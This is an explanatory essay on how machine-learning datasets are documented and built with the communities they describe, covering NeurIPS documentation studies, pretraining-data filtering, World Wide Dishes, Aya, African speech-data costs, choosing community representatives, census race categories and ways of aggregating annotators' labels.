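A datasheet describes the finished dataset. A record of the selection process also covers what the builders considered and rejected, who decided, and why. The difference matters for marginalised communities because a datasheet for C4 could accurately state that it contains English web pages without mentioning how much African American Language the blocklist had removed. *The State of Data Curation at NeurIPS* (Bhardwaj, Gujral and colleagues, 2024) warns that builders often write down what they decided but not why, so the reasons are lost to later users of the data.

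Managers usually fill in these documents, although annotators may know more about what happened. An annotator may remember an instruction that nobody could follow, or a label that the client changed halfway through. A manager may not know about these problems, or may prefer not to mention them to the client. For *Documenting Data Production Processes* (2022), Milagros Miceli and colleagues spent two and a half years with data workers at outsourcing companies in Argentina and Bulgaria, holding 33 interviews and five design workshops. They argued for documenting how people produce the data as well as the resulting dataset.

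Some information cannot go into a public document. *AI Competitions and Benchmarks* (2024) points out that data protection rules may prohibit dataset builders from storing or disclosing attributes such as race and belief, so outsiders cannot check whether a dataset includes the groups it should. In a small community, even someone's age and former job may be enough to identify them.

The following record is for an invented dataset of oral histories. It combines parts of a datasheet, a data statement and a selection record.

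| Entry | Contents |
|---|---|
| Mission | To document work in the town's fish canneries in the words of the people who did it |
| Use | Training and testing speech recognition for the local dialect |
| Recordings | 61 hours from 48 speakers, made in homes and a union hall |
| Speakers | 31 women and 17 men, aged 58 to 91; 40 grew up in the town and 8 came as migrant workers |
| Selection | The team invited 70 people. Nine declined and five withdrew after recording. The team rejected eight recordings because of background noise; six of these came from one housing estate beside a main road |
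| Transcription | Two residents wrote down dialect words as spoken and settled disagreements together |
| Absent by choice | Managers, because the company's own archive covers them |
| Absent for other reasons | Most residents of the estate; migrants who left when the canneries closed; people whose speech a stroke has affected; anyone under 58 |
| Unsuitable uses | Identifying speakers; judging job applicants by accent; modelling how young people in the town talk |

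The seemingly neutral rule about background noise removed most of one estate's speakers. An ordinary description, such as "48 speakers, clear audio", would be accurate but would omit this. The team could return to the estate with better microphones only because somebody had noted where the rejected recordings came from.

A dataset's builders can't list every group it leaves out, because they can only name people they have thought of. An outside source can help them find gaps. For example, if an old payroll showed that 40% of cannery workers were migrants, the team would know that the 17% in its dataset was far too low.

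### How well do builders document their datasets?

Much of the evidence comes from NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference that opened a track for datasets and benchmarks in 2021. Its organisers ask for documentation, so the datasets there probably have better records than most.

*On the Readiness of Scientific Data for a Fair and Transparent Use* (2024) compared 232 papers from the track with papers in data journals, which publish descriptions of scientific datasets. Of the NeurIPS papers, 65% discussed how far users could generalise from the data, compared with 8% in the journals, and 58% discussed social concerns, compared with 12%. Among papers on language datasets, 72% of those from NeurIPS described the context of the speech, compared with 17% of those in the journals. Some of the gap in discussion of social concerns may be harmless, because many scientific datasets have nothing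 to do with people.

Bhardwaj and colleagues applied a stricter test, using 18 criteria drawn from data curation, a field with roots in libraries and archives. They refined the criteria over several rounds. In the final round, two reviewers scored each of 30 datasets chosen at random from those published in the NeurIPS track between 2021 and 2023. Every dataset met the minimum standard for explaining its purpose, and 93% met it for collection, processing and annotation. The best dataset met 86% of the minimum standards and the worst met 39%.

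None of the 30 datasets passed on "context awareness", which required a statement from the builders about how their own backgrounds and positions might have shaped the data. A list of their employers did not count. Few computer scientists have ever been expected to write such a statement, so the result reflects the customs of the field as much as anyone's carelessness. Still, a reader could not tell from the documentation how the builders saw their own relation to the people described.

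The conference's requirements became stricter between 2021 and 2023, but documentation did not improve. The median dataset met 78% of the minimum standards in 2021 and 61% in 2023, and the share of datasets with a datasheet or similar document fell from 80% to 50%. With only ten datasets a year, the decline could be due to chance, and Bhardwaj and colleagues say only that they found no evidence of improvement.

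In 2025 the organisers required Croissant, a standard machine-readable format for describing datasets. *Croissant Baker* (2026) found a retrievable Croissant file for 426 of the 497 accepted papers (86%). The format has a Responsible AI extension with fields for collection practices, biases and sensitive content, but NeurIPS (2025) reported that few authors used it. In the same report, 11% of the reviewers who answered a survey had judged the datasets from the papers alone.

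The rules changed again in 2026, when the hosting guidelines for the NeurIPS Evaluations and Datasets Track began to require a minimal set of Responsible AI fields. Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026) told authors in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* that the organisers would flag submissions without these fields. Authors use NeurIPS's *Croissant RAI Metadata Editor* to list the tasks their dataset does not suit and the conditions in which they expect it to fail.

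The 2025 figures suggest that authors fill in compulsory fields but leave most optional ones blank. Software can check that an author has written something under "limitations", but checking that the answer is honest or complete is much harder. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) criticises the conference's policies for still mainly calling for descriptions of datasets, and proposes rubrics to measure their quality as well.

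Pretraining datasets are much larger and their documentation varies more. Desai and colleagues compared WebText with three later collections: The Pile, by the volunteer group that became EleutherAI; ROOTS, by a workshop of more than 1,000 researchers from 60 countries; and Dolma, by the Allen Institute for AI.

| Dataset | How the builders judged quality | What they did about offensive text | What outsiders could inspect |
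|---|---|---|---|
| WebText | Reddit votes | Blocklist | A list of the most frequent web domains |
| The Pile | A standard tool for Common Crawl text; no filter for other sources | Mostly described it and left it in | Notes on each component, and some code |
| ROOTS | Rules against repetitive pages and search-engine spam | Removed documents with many flagged words, using a separate list for each language | An account of the decisions and a search tool |
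| Dolma | Rules partly taken from earlier datasets | Different filters for different sources | An account of the decisions, the code and a search tool |

The search tools partly serve as a finding aid. Speakers of a dialect can search ROOTS for their own words and see what it contains, which no datasheet would let them do, but they still cannot see what the filters removed.

Poor records matter more when other people reuse a dataset. OpenAI never released WebText, but outsiders rebuilt it as OpenWebText, and The Pile included that version. Developers then trained many models on The Pile, so Reddit users' votes helped select text for projects whose developers had not chosen that rule.

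### Cost, scale and the power of curators

Jo and Gebru accept that their proposals would take a lot of time and money. They argue that consortia could share the expense, and that large institutions have shown such investment is possible by adopting datasheets and similar documents. That adoption is weak evidence, because filling in a datasheet costs far less than hiring people to choose the data. Checking documentation is also fairly quick; the reviewers who worked with Bhardwaj and colleagues needed about an hour per dataset in the later rounds.

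Scale is a harder problem. At one minute per document, reading WebText's 8 million documents would take 133,000 hours, or about 67 years of full-time work, and Dolma is 135 times as large. But the curators at Hoover first judge a group of sources as a whole, without appraising every page before they accept a collection. A dataset builder could likewise judge websites instead of pages. This would help most where one web domain supplies most of a language's text from one region, as Al Ghussin and colleagues often found. One fluent reader could probably tell in an afternoon whether such a domain is a newspaper or a machine-translated content farm.

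Desai and colleagues suggest another way to combine human judgement with automatic filters. Members of a community would help define what counts as offensive or good text, and engineers would build filters from those criteria. Such a filter might keep a word that a group uses about itself but that a general blocklist would remove. Desai and colleagues offer this as a direction for research and do not test it. They also warn that such schemes can add to the work marginalised people already do on data.

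Companies also have different goals from archives, which exist to preserve heritage. A company mostly wants data about its likely customers and has good reason to keep that data secret. Jo and Gebru acknowledge this and leave the question of business models to other researchers. Their proposals are therefore easier to imagine at a university or non-profit than at a firm whose competitors could benefit from seeing its collection policy.

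Finally, an interventionist approach gives power to whoever chooses the data, and political or social pressure can influence their choices. Jo and Gebru reply that several people working in layers spread this power more widely than a single engineer compiling a dataset. That is true only if the people differ from one another. Archives, with their mostly white staff, had codes of ethics for decades and still neglected most of the population. Huang and Liem want curators to stop claiming to be neutral and consider how their own backgrounds affect their choices, but this also depends on the curators' goodwill.

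Scraping still involves deciding what to collect, because somebody chooses the website and the filter. A written policy at least gives people outside the project something specific to dispute. Jo and Gebru also propose that governance bodies audit the collectors. To judge whether a collector had treated a group fairly, auditors would need to see what the collector had rejected, which few dataset builders currently record.

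## How is a dataset built with the people it describes?

At the Hoover archives, a committee decides what to collect, and the people who appear in the records have no say in it. Most language datasets are also collected without giving the people in them a say. Caselli, Cibin and colleagues (2021), in *Guiding Principles for Participatory Design-inspired Natural Language Processing*, searched the main online library of language-technology papers for the word "community". The search returned 100 results, which may be the search tool's limit. Only nine of the papers described any engagement with a community of speakers, and none involved the speakers in designing the technology.

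Caselli and colleagues want researchers to borrow from participatory design, which grew out of Scandinavian trade unions' efforts around 1980 to let workers shape the technology they used on the job. They also warn of participation-washing, in which organisers hold workshops and similar events but participants have no real influence on the result.

### Top-down and bottom-up collection

Hall and colleagues divide crowdsourcing into two forms. In top-down crowdsourcing, a company or researcher sets the task and other people carry it out. An intermediary such as Scale AI or Amazon Mechanical Turk often contracts and directs the workers. Suppose a firm asks workers in Kampala to photograph their breakfast and label it "bread", "cereal", "eggs" or "other". A worker who eats last night's beans can choose "other" but cannot tell the firm that its list is wrong.

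In bottom-up crowdsourcing, any member of a community can contribute, and contributors can change parts of the project, including what it collects. Most contributors are volunteers.

Top-down projects are easier to run at scale, and they do not have to treat workers badly. The annotators of ORBIT, an image dataset, came from a company that also teaches its employees technical skills. But top-down projects reach only people who do data work, so they leave out most grandmothers, for example. Companies may also flag an account as fraudulent if several people seem to share it, even though a household may have only one computer.

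Hall and colleagues' two forms combine who can take part with who sets the task. But the people who take part may not set the task, because organisers can let anyone join and still fix every question in advance.

### Building World Wide Dishes

World Wide Dishes is a dataset of dishes and the customs around them, which researchers built to test image generators and other models. Siobhan Mackenzie Hall, a South African researcher at Oxford, started it in October 2023 and invited colleagues from African machine learning groups to co-lead it. The team built a website in January and February 2024, recruited helpers in March and ran a month-long campaign for contributions in April.

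People took part in three roles:

- Contributors described dishes from their own lives and commented on other people's entries.
- Ambassadors recruited contributors from their home regions, helped them with the form and passed their complaints to the organisers.
- Organisers ran the website, processed the data and managed the project.

Every organiser was also an ambassador, and every ambassador was also a contributor.

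Before the campaign, the team held focus groups about the form. Participants explained what an outsider would need to know about their dishes, and the organisers added fields for it. Hall and colleagues admit they would not have known to ask about many of these details, such as the utensils or the time of day. Contributors could also name a region and a cultural group as well as a country. Ingredients have their own field, partly because one dish may contain cassava in one region and maize meal in another.

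Ambassadors warned that many people in their regions had only 2G, a mobile standard from the 1990s that is too slow for most modern websites. The team therefore designed the site for phones and did the heavy computing elsewhere. About 62% of contributors used a phone. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, network restrictions blocked some people from the site, so an ambassador entered their dishes. The organisers also accepted entries from that country in French, translated them by machine and had a native speaker check the results. Other contributors could translate the English form in their browser or ask an ambassador for help, but had to answer in English, except for names that had no translation.

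### A consent form that people could read but not understand

Contributors had to give consent before they could describe a dish. At first the site showed them the whole form that Oxford's ethics reviewers had approved. During testing, ambassadors reported that people could read it in their own language but could not understand it. Terms such as "cookies" meant little even in translation. The organisers and ambassadors then wrote a short page about the project's purpose, its procedures and how it protected privacy, with a link to the full form. Hall and colleagues do not report testing whether contributors understood the short page better.

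Caselli and colleagues describe two opposite mistakes researchers make when asking for consent. One is to use unfamiliar terms, so that people agree to something they have not understood. The other is to assume that people know nothing about technology, when most of them use some every day. Caselli and colleagues suggest comparing the new system with things people already know, and say researchers must accept a refusal even if it ends the project. This advice is sensible but untested, because Caselli and colleagues drew it from their own experience, mostly in Europe, and from two fictional scenarios.

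Researchers can also combine written consent with a conversation. For *SAFARI* (2026), a collection of stereotypes from sub-Saharan Africa, interviewers surveyed people by telephone. Participants consented in writing beforehand, and the interviewers also told them how the project would store and protect their data. Participants knew the payment in advance and could decline any question or withdraw without penalty. The interview lasted no more than 15 minutes.

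### WhatsApp, office hours and photographs

The organisers of World Wide Dishes planned to communicate through mailing lists and social media, which seemed more professional. Contributors immediately asked for WhatsApp groups. The organisers hesitated because they would be using their personal accounts, with no boundary between work and private life, but they agreed. Ambassadors ran their own region's group in its own language and decided how to structure the conversation.

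Photographs caused the most trouble. The team wanted to publish the dataset openly, so each picture had to be either the contributor's own or one whose owner allowed reuse. The form explained this, but many people still uploaded pictures they had found online, so the team started regular office hours to explain the rule. People also came when they had no usable photograph of a dish or were unsure which utensils to list, and the group completed the entry together. The organisers changed the form in response to some of their complaints.

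The organisers still had to delete many pictures. To fill the gaps, they searched the internet for images that were free to reuse and had local ambassadors confirm that these showed the right dish. Only 71 of the 372 images in the final dataset are contributors' own uploads. Although the project set out to correct how the web represents food, about four in five of its pictures came from the web.

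### Who decides where a dish comes from?

Many dishes belong to several countries because of trade, war, migration and borders drawn without regard for the people living there. The organisers asked contributors about food from their own lives and refused to rule on any dish's origin or authenticity. As a result, 101 dishes in the dataset are linked to more than one region. The Egyptian ambassador said the project had shown how much of "Egyptian" cuisine came from elsewhere.

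The team still had to make some judgements, such as whether two entries from the same country described the same dish and should be merged. It also asked ambassadors about inconsistent entries, and they sometimes went back to the contributor. This division of work is reasonable, because contributors can misspell a name but are unlikely to be wrong about what their family ate at Eid. However, relying on their accounts makes the dataset harder to use as a test, because two people may give different ingredients for the same dish and both be right.

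### What the ambassadors did

Hall and colleagues identify three kinds of work that ambassadors did: building trust, making participation accessible, and explaining the cultural context of the data. The office hours and the changes to the website and consent form come under accessibility.

Trust often came from years of earlier work. The Nigerian ambassador had organised free classes with AI Saturdays Lagos, a volunteer teaching group, for more than six years, and thought people contributed because they knew they would not be taken advantage of. General appeals were less effective. The Egyptian ambassador kept posting on social media but got fewer entries than hoped, and began writing to people individually. The project could not pay anyone, so ambassadors were asking friends and relatives to work for free, and some were careful about whom they asked.

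Ambassadors also used their knowledge of their regions to find missing data. The Egyptian ambassador timed requests for Ramadan and Eid al-Fitr, when families cook dishes they make only then. The Nigerian ambassador noticed that the dataset had little from the Hausa, one of the country's three largest ethnic groups, and asked a Hausa acquaintance to share the website. Several contributors found nothing reliable online about food they had grown up with, so they phoned their mothers and grandmothers.

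*Pashto Common Voice* (2026) describes a different kind of mediator, a "language technology broker" who has media contacts and standing in the community and can explain a project in plain terms. The Pashto team collected 147 hours of people reading sentences aloud on Common Voice, Mozilla's platform for donated speech. The team found that broadcast coverage did far more for recruitment than any technical step, but only because they had already built a following on social media in Pashto. The difference in tasks may explain why this seems to contradict the Egyptian ambassador's experience. Reading a sentence takes a few seconds, while an entry in World Wide Dishes has 14 fields and may require calling a relative.

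*Recognizing Every Voice* (2025) collected speech from Bhojpuri-speaking women in rural India. Village health workers and nurse-midwives helped the women use a recording app. Few of the women had smartphones and the signal was poor, so the team moved the sessions to village health centres and shared a handful of devices. A woman may well trust her nurse more than a visiting researcher, but she may find it harder to say no to someone whose care she relies on.

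### What World Wide Dishes achieved

The project involved 12 organisers and 162 ambassadors and contributors. They described 765 dishes from 106 countries, with names in 131 languages.

In *The World Wide Recipe*, Magomere, Ishida and colleagues (2024) compared the dish names in World Wide Dishes with those in World Cuisines, a collection of 2,414 dishes from Wikipedia and its sister sites. They found no match for 462 of the World Wide Dishes names, though some of these may be spelling variants, which the comparison could not always detect. World Cuisines has ten entries for Italian stuffed pasta but only a single "pottage" label, while contributors to World Wide Dishes supplied three pottages from Nigeria alone: adalu, úkwà and akìdì.

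Coverage was very uneven. Africa had 512 dishes, Asia 172, Europe 58, North America 39, South America 11 and Oceania 3. These add up to more than 765 because a dish can belong to several continents. A country's total could depend on very few people. The project's public leaderboard showed 103 dishes from 22 people in Nigeria, 85 from four people in Algeria and 33 from one person in the Philippines.

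This pattern follows from the recruitment method. Most organisers belonged to African machine learning networks and recruited people they knew. Contributors and ambassadors had an average age of about 31, and the oldest was 62, although the organisers had hoped to reach older generations. Older people's knowledge entered the dataset through their children and grandchildren, but the younger relatives chose the dishes.

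Hall and colleagues draw five lessons:

1. Give mediators a formal role in the project, and support them.
2. Look for groups that already collect data in the community, and learn what they want before starting something new.
3. Let people answer together, since much cultural knowledge is spread across a family.
4. Set aside money and time to check that the project has the right to use each item.
5. Be honest about what taking part can achieve. Better data will not undo centuries of discrimination, and "participate or be excluded" is a poor basis for consent.

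The third lesson is the most practical for companies, whose rules against shared accounts would have shut out many of these contributors. The first lesson, that ambassadors were essential, has weaker support than it seems to, because all but one of the authors had been ambassadors and were partly judging their own work. Their evidence includes project documents and reflections that nine of them wrote or recorded about four months after the campaign. The remaining author, who had joined later, set the questions. Contributors' views appear only as ambassadors remembered them, and people who ignored the invitation do not appear at all. The project also had no region without an ambassador for comparison. The closest substitute is the failed social media appeals, which do suggest that personal contact mattered.

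Hall and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They say that they would have preferred to pay contributors but had no funding, and that the method is slow and hard to scale.

### How volunteers and machines produced Aya

World Wide Dishes took the idea of ambassadors from Aya, a much larger project run by Cohere For AI, the research arm of the Canadian company Cohere. Aya aimed to teach language models to follow instructions in languages other than English. Developers do this by training a model on prompts, such as questions, paired with good answers. One Malay volunteer wrote a prompt asking what nasi lemak was and answered it with a paragraph about rice cooked in coconut milk.

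Singh, Vargus and colleagues (2024) report in *Aya Dataset* that 2,997 volunteers in 119 countries registered over eight months. They could write new pairs, edit existing ones or rate other people's work. Language ambassadors recruited and encouraged speakers of their own languages. Volunteers could sign in only through Discord, a chat service, until the team learned that some countries blocked it or hardly used it.

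Hall and colleagues cite Aya's 513 million items as a sign that bottom-up methods can produce large datasets. That figure is for the Aya Collection, most of which came from templates and machine translation. Fluent speakers wrote templates that turned 44 existing datasets into prompts and answers. For example, a template might put "What is this article about?" in front of every story in a news dataset, so one human sentence yields thousands of pairs. The team also used a model to translate 19 datasets into 101 languages. The part that people wrote or edited pair by pair, the Aya Dataset, is about 2,500 times smaller than the full collection.

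| Part of Aya | Pairs | Who or what produced them |
|---|---|---|
| New pairs | 138,844 | Volunteers, from scratch |
| Edited volunteer pairs | 43,641 | Volunteers, improving one another's work |
| Edited pairs from other sources | 21,629 | Volunteers, correcting older, templated or machine-translated data |
| Aya Collection | About 513 million | Templates and machine translation |

The first three rows make up the Aya Dataset's 204,114 pairs in 65 languages. Even some of these took little human work, because an edited pair counted if the volunteer had changed as few as five characters. Singh and colleagues still describe it as the largest dataset of its kind written or edited by hand. Volunteers who rated samples approved about 81% of the new pairs, compared with about 50% of those from an older collection called xP3.

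The number of languages shows little about how many people contributed to each. The median language had 15 annotators, but 12 languages had five or fewer, and Zulu and Sindhi had one each. The amount of data was also uneven, with 14,597 pairs in Malagasy and 79 in Kurdish. About 68% of registered users were men, and more than two thirds were between 18 and 35. The average annotator was active for five days. The project also lost volunteers because of conflicts in their home countries. A group of 35 Burmese speakers started well but withdrew when fighting spread in Myanmar, and the Armenian ambassador left because of a conflict in Armenia.

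Aya's recruitment was bottom-up, and volunteers chose what to write about. The Telugu ambassador made sure the data included as many poems as possible in a traditional form called Sathakam. Volunteers also argued with the coordinators over what counted as a separate language, and Wolof, which was not on the original list, was added because enough people contributed to it. But the organisers set the format and awarded points. Halfway through, they introduced a quality score and urged people to turn short answers into full sentences or paragraphs, after which answers became noticeably longer. A model trained on Aya may therefore give long answers partly because of the scoring, regardless of how speakers of the language usually answer.

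Contributors could also get the prompt-and-answer format wrong. One volunteer made 3,684 contributions in three languages, often using part of a text as the prompt and the rest as the answer without adding an instruction. Peer review was meant to catch such problems, but it works poorly in a language with only one annotator.

### Collecting from people who do not write the language

World Wide Dishes and Aya both relied on typing, which excludes people who cannot read and many fluent speakers of languages that schools do not teach.

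*ELR-1000* (2025) describes an app used to collect material about cooking in endangered Indigenous languages of India, often from people who had never done digital work before. The app gave instructions through icons and recorded speech. Cooks took photographs while they worked and added spoken or written explanations later, so they did not have to stop cooking to answer questions. The app stored entries on the phone until there was a connection, and people could check and correct them before sending.

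A project can collect data in person and still be top-down. For *Oral to Web* (2026), 16 collectors spent 90 days recording 77 speakers of 41 languages in Bangladesh. They usually worked with two speakers of each language for about three days. The speakers translated spoken Bengali words and then increasingly difficult sentences, and finally acted out set situations. Using the same template throughout makes the languages easy to compare. But the researchers chose the concepts in advance, and a word with no Bengali equivalent could come up only by chance, when speakers were acting out the situations.

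A project in Mali gave speakers more freedom. *Dealing with the Hard Facts of Low-Resource African NLP* (Diarra, Coulibaly and colleagues, 2025) describes how RobotsMali, a laboratory in Bamako, recorded 612 hours of Bambara from 512 people. Bambara has more than 15 million speakers, but few of them can write it. The laboratory trained facilitators who knew the language and gave them a simple phone app. A facilitator found a quiet place, asked a question aloud about a familiar subject such as farming or health, and let the person talk. Software then removed the silences, which left 423 hours of speech. A speech recognition model produced rough transcripts for people to correct.

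### What spoken data cost

Correcting the transcripts took far more time than recording the speech. *Cost Analysis of Human-corrected Transcription for Predominately Oral Languages* (Diarra, Coulibaly and Leventhal, 2025) reports that ten transcribers corrected 53.6 hours of audio in 25 working days. Assuming everyone worked eight hours a day, each hour of speech took an estimated 36 hours of work. The figure was about 30 hours when three of the transcribers were observed for a day in an office, without the power cuts and bad connections they had at home. Professional transcribers of English usually need three to six hours for each hour of speech.

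Transcribing Bambara was slow mainly because Malian schools teach in French. All nine transcribers who answered a survey had a degree and rated their Bambara highly, but six had been studying it formally for less than three years. They had to work out how to spell words they had used all their lives. Retraining the laboratory's model on 98 hours of corrected speech helped. The team then got through 45 hours of audio in about 800 hours of work, or roughly 18 hours of work for each hour of audio. Even so, the published dataset has human-corrected transcripts for only 159 of its 423 hours.

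The project behind *AfriVoices-KE* (2026), a speech dataset for Kenyan languages, paid speakers 2,000 shillings ($16) for each hour of usable recording and transcribers 5,000 shillings ($38) an hour. For Maasai and Somali, a recruitment coordinator earned 700 shillings for each person who completed an hour. The project also paid for the fieldworkers' accommodation, meals, airtime and venues.

These rates give a rough budget for a hypothetical one-day session in a Maasai town, where one fieldworker stays one night and collects an hour of usable speech from each of 20 people.

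| Item | Kenyan shillings |
|---|---|
| Speakers, 20 × 2,000 | 40,000 |
| Recruitment coordinator, 20 × 700 | 14,000 |
| Venue and one night's accommodation, at the highest rates | 10,000 |
| Three meals and airtime for the fieldworker | 4,000 |
| Refreshments for speakers, 20 × 200 | 4,000 |
| Transcription, 20 × 5,000, if the rate is per hour of audio | 100,000 |

The recordings would cost 72,000 shillings, or about $560, before transport. Transcription would add another $760, without anyone to review it.

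Projects can avoid transcription by asking people to read prepared sentences, but then somebody has to write or translate those sentences. For *NaijaS2ST* (2026), a test of speech translation in Nigerian languages, more than 250 people each recorded about 250 sentences for $15. At that rate, 250 people would cost $3,750, while translating the sentences cost over $11,000. The team decided not to rely on volunteers because it needed so many recordings.

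Validating recordings is also a bottleneck for volunteers. *Building Community-Centred NLP Resources for Puno Quechua* (2026) describes a project in Peru that worked with a local group, Illariy Ch'aska, from the planning stage and thanked volunteers with certificates and vouchers. The volunteers recorded about 35 hours each of read and spontaneous speech. By publication, they had validated 88% of the read speech but only 15% of the spontaneous speech.

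Recording people reading aloud is cheaper than recording spontaneous speech, but it excludes anyone who cannot read the language, and people do not talk the way they read. The Malian team recorded spontaneous speech but made the language more uniform so that a first model would be easier to train. They worked mostly in the south, near the capital, and facilitators discouraged speakers from slipping into French, as Malians constantly do. They also recorded unequal numbers of men and women, for what Diarra and colleagues call cultural and security reasons. The team warns that a model trained on these recordings will struggle with ordinary conversation in Mali.

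## Who speaks for a community, and who chooses the labels?

People who help build a dataset on a community's behalf are rarely typical members of it. They have to understand consent forms, answer the organisers' messages and find the time, so they tend to be educated, well connected and urban. Hall and colleagues, for example, recruited for World Wide Dishes partly through AI networks.

Networks of marginalised people have the same problem. *Towards participatory speech dataset curation* (2026) describes a plan to collect queer people's speech and discusses recruiting through Queer in AI, a community of researchers. Most of its members come from richer countries and speak English, so the recordings would over-represent more privileged queer people. The paper suggests also approaching queer organisations elsewhere in the world.

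An unusual person can still be a good mediator. The trouble starts when organisers treat a few people's answers as the community's own.

### Four ways to choose representatives

*RelAItionship Building* (Kim, Balloli and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 AI projects that involved outside participants. Researchers usually started recruitment, mostly through organisations, social media, websites, adverts and formal events. Many papers left out these details, so readers cannot tell who never heard about the project. The review also cites 2024 research in which 70% of the AI practitioners interviewed said their samples were not inclusive enough.

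Suppose a team wants 40 Deaf people from one city to help build a sign-language dataset. It could find them in four ways.

| Method | What the team does | Whom it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Existing organisations | Asks a Deaf club and a charity to suggest people | People who belong to neither, or who disagree with those in charge |
| Open call | Posts a signed video online | People who are offline, busy or wary of researchers |
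| Purposive sampling | Reserves places for older signers, migrants and parents | Anyone in a category the team did not think of |
| Random selection | Draws names from a list of residents | People who are not on the list or who decline, and most members of a small group |

*Prompt Commons* (2025) used the first method in Montréal. Members of disability, immigrant, seniors', women's, LGBTQ+ and neighbourhood groups wrote 443 short descriptions of city life, which the project team expanded to 3,317, partly by paraphrasing. The word "wheelchair" appeared in 7.6% of the expanded set, but LGBTQ+ and Indigenous terms appeared in only 0.7% to 1.4%. The team saw this as a gap to fill with targeted recruitment. Word counts are a rough measure, though, since a gay resident may write about something unrelated to being gay, such as the need for more benches.

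Some people also drop out after responding to an open call. For *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) recruited people to label posts containing slurs by advertising in networks for Black, queer and women AI researchers. Of the 54 people who filled in the first survey, 21 finished the task and each received a $45 gift card. The people who find such posts most upsetting may well have been among those who dropped out.

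Random selection prevents anyone from favouring their friends, but finding members of a small group this way takes a large sample. If one resident in 500 uses the sign language, the team would need to contact about 20,000 people to find its 40 signers. It could instead start from a list of Deaf residents, but such a list may not exist, and the residents may not want anyone to compile one. The team would probably do better to start with the club, compare the volunteers with whatever is known about the city's signers, and then look for the kinds of signers who are missing.

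### Racial categories in the US census

No matter who takes part, someone has to decide which answers they can give. Jo and Gebru illustrate this with the race categories of the United States census, which changed considerably between 1860 and 1890.

The instructions in the Department of the Interior's *1860 Census* told officials to write "B" for a black person, "M" for a "mulatto" (a person of mixed ancestry), and "Ind." for an Indian. Officials left the space blank for white people. They recorded enslaved people on a separate form, normally by number under the owner's name, and did not count "Indians not taxed". American Indians made up about 0.1% of the 1860 population, according to Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Census Bureau measures racial and ethnic identity* (2025). That figure is low partly because the census excluded "Indians not taxed".

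By 1890 there were eight categories: white, black, mulatto, quadroon, octoroon, Chinese, Japanese and Indian. The instructions, which a census data project reproduces as IPUMS's *1890 Census*, defined four of them by fractions of "black blood":

- "black" meant three quarters or more;
- "mulatto" meant three eighths to five eighths;
- "quadroon" meant one quarter;
- "octoroon" meant one eighth or any trace.

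Someone with eleven sixteenths Black ancestry fell between "mulatto" and "black", and an official at the door had no way to measure such fractions. The instructions gave no fractions for Chinese, Japanese or Indian ancestry. A program trained on both censuses without the instructions would treat quadroons as a new population that had appeared within thirty years.

Jo and Gebru write that people could choose among these options, but the officials filled in the forms. In 1860 they were supposed to read the entries back so that the household could correct mistakes, but any correction had to come from the government's list. According to Pew Research Center's *What Census Calls Us*, census-takers commonly determined people's race until 1950, and Americans could choose their own from 1960 and more than one from 2000. In a June 2025 survey, 46% of Americans said the federal government should ask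 about race in its surveys, while a third said it should not (Pew Research Center, 2025).

Labels for texts can be just as local. In *Cultural Adaptation in Large Language Models for Political Discourse*, Zaghouani (2026) discusses fieldwork in Senegal on the Wolof word *demokaraasi*, which for the speakers studied had more to do with solidarity and collective security than with choosing between candidates. An annotator who applied an English definition of "supports democracy" to Wolof speeches would mislabel some of them. Zaghouani wants communities to help define the labels, as contributors did when they changed the labels used by Tattle, an Indian technology group. The paper does not test whether this produces better data.

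### Self-description and perceived identity

Software that guesses gender from faces usually has only two answers. Jo and Gebru cite Os Keyes on the social and economic dangers of gender labelling for trans people, and a study by Foad Hamidi and colleagues in which non-binary and gender-nonconforming people overwhelmingly objected to such software. Adding a third answer would not fully meet the objection, because the software would still be guessing from appearance. Audits of bias often depend on the same guesses. Hong and colleagues, for example, counted men and women in an image dataset using software that sorted faces into those two groups.

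Free-text answers let people use their own words, but researchers have to group the answers before they can count them. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) analysed how annotators' backgrounds affect their labels. To keep the statistics manageable, they merged some combinations of races and left out annotators who had given more than one sexuality or religion or had preferred not to answer. Keeping the original answers beside the grouped ones would at least let later researchers group them differently.

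Jo and Gebru would normally represent people as they prefer, but make an exception for evidence of discrimination, where how others saw them may matter more. For example, a letting agent might turn away a Brazilian woman because he takes her for an Arab. If a dataset of complaints records only how she describes herself, it will show discrimination against a Brazilian, and nobody will notice that the agent turns away everyone who looks Arab to him. The dataset needs separate fields for her self-description and the agent's perception of her, with a note of the evidence for that perception.

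Sometimes neither field is the right one. Jo and Gebru give the example of software that screens photographs of skin for melanoma. Its developers need to know whether it works on all skin types, and a patient's ethnicity is only a rough guide to skin type.

### Ten annotators and one phrase

Suppose ten annotators read a phrase about a minority. The seven outsiders call it harmless, while the three members of the minority call it demeaning. The dataset's builders can turn these ten answers into a label in several ways.

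| Method | Result | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Harmless, by 7 to 3 | The minority loses whenever the outsiders agree |
| Full distribution | 70% harmless, 30% demeaning | It does not show who the 30% are |
| Weighting, with half the total for each group | A tie | Somebody has to choose the weights, and three people carry half the decision |
| Community panel | Demeaning, if the three represent the panel's view | The result depends on who sits on the panel, and discussion can hide dissent |

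Majority vote is the usual way to choose a label. It works well when annotators disagree through carelessness, since careless mistakes tend to cancel out, but badly when the disagreement has a pattern. If a tenth of the annotators belong to a group and five randomly chosen annotators label each post, members of the group will outnumber the other annotators on fewer than 1% of posts. In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) argue that the group's view deserves special attention when a post is about them, because they would suffer the harm and probably know most about it.

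Keeping the full distribution preserves their answers. However, the same 70–30 split could come from three random people who misread the phrase. A moderation program must also still either remove the post or leave it up.

Weighting the answers makes the choice explicit. In the example, each member's answer has to count for more than 2⅓ times as much as an outsider's before "demeaning" wins. No statistical formula can supply the weight, because it depends on how much the builders think the members' view should matter. Three members are also a small sample. Even if the minority were evenly split over the phrase, there would be a one in eight chance that three randomly chosen members all found it demeaning.

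A panel could discuss the phrase and explain its decision, which might reveal that the phrase is an insult in only one region. But the builders would again face the problems of choosing representatives, and they cannot convene a panel for each of 100,000 posts.

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes an automated compromise that uses a model trained to predict how each annotator in a dataset would rate a new post. A moderator specifies a jury, such as six women and six men from four racial groups. The software repeatedly picks matching annotators and predicts their ratings, then reports the typical verdict. Eighteen moderators of online communities designed juries in which the share of non-white people was 2.9 times that in the original dataset, and the share of non-binary people was 31.5 times. These juries changed 14% of the classifications.

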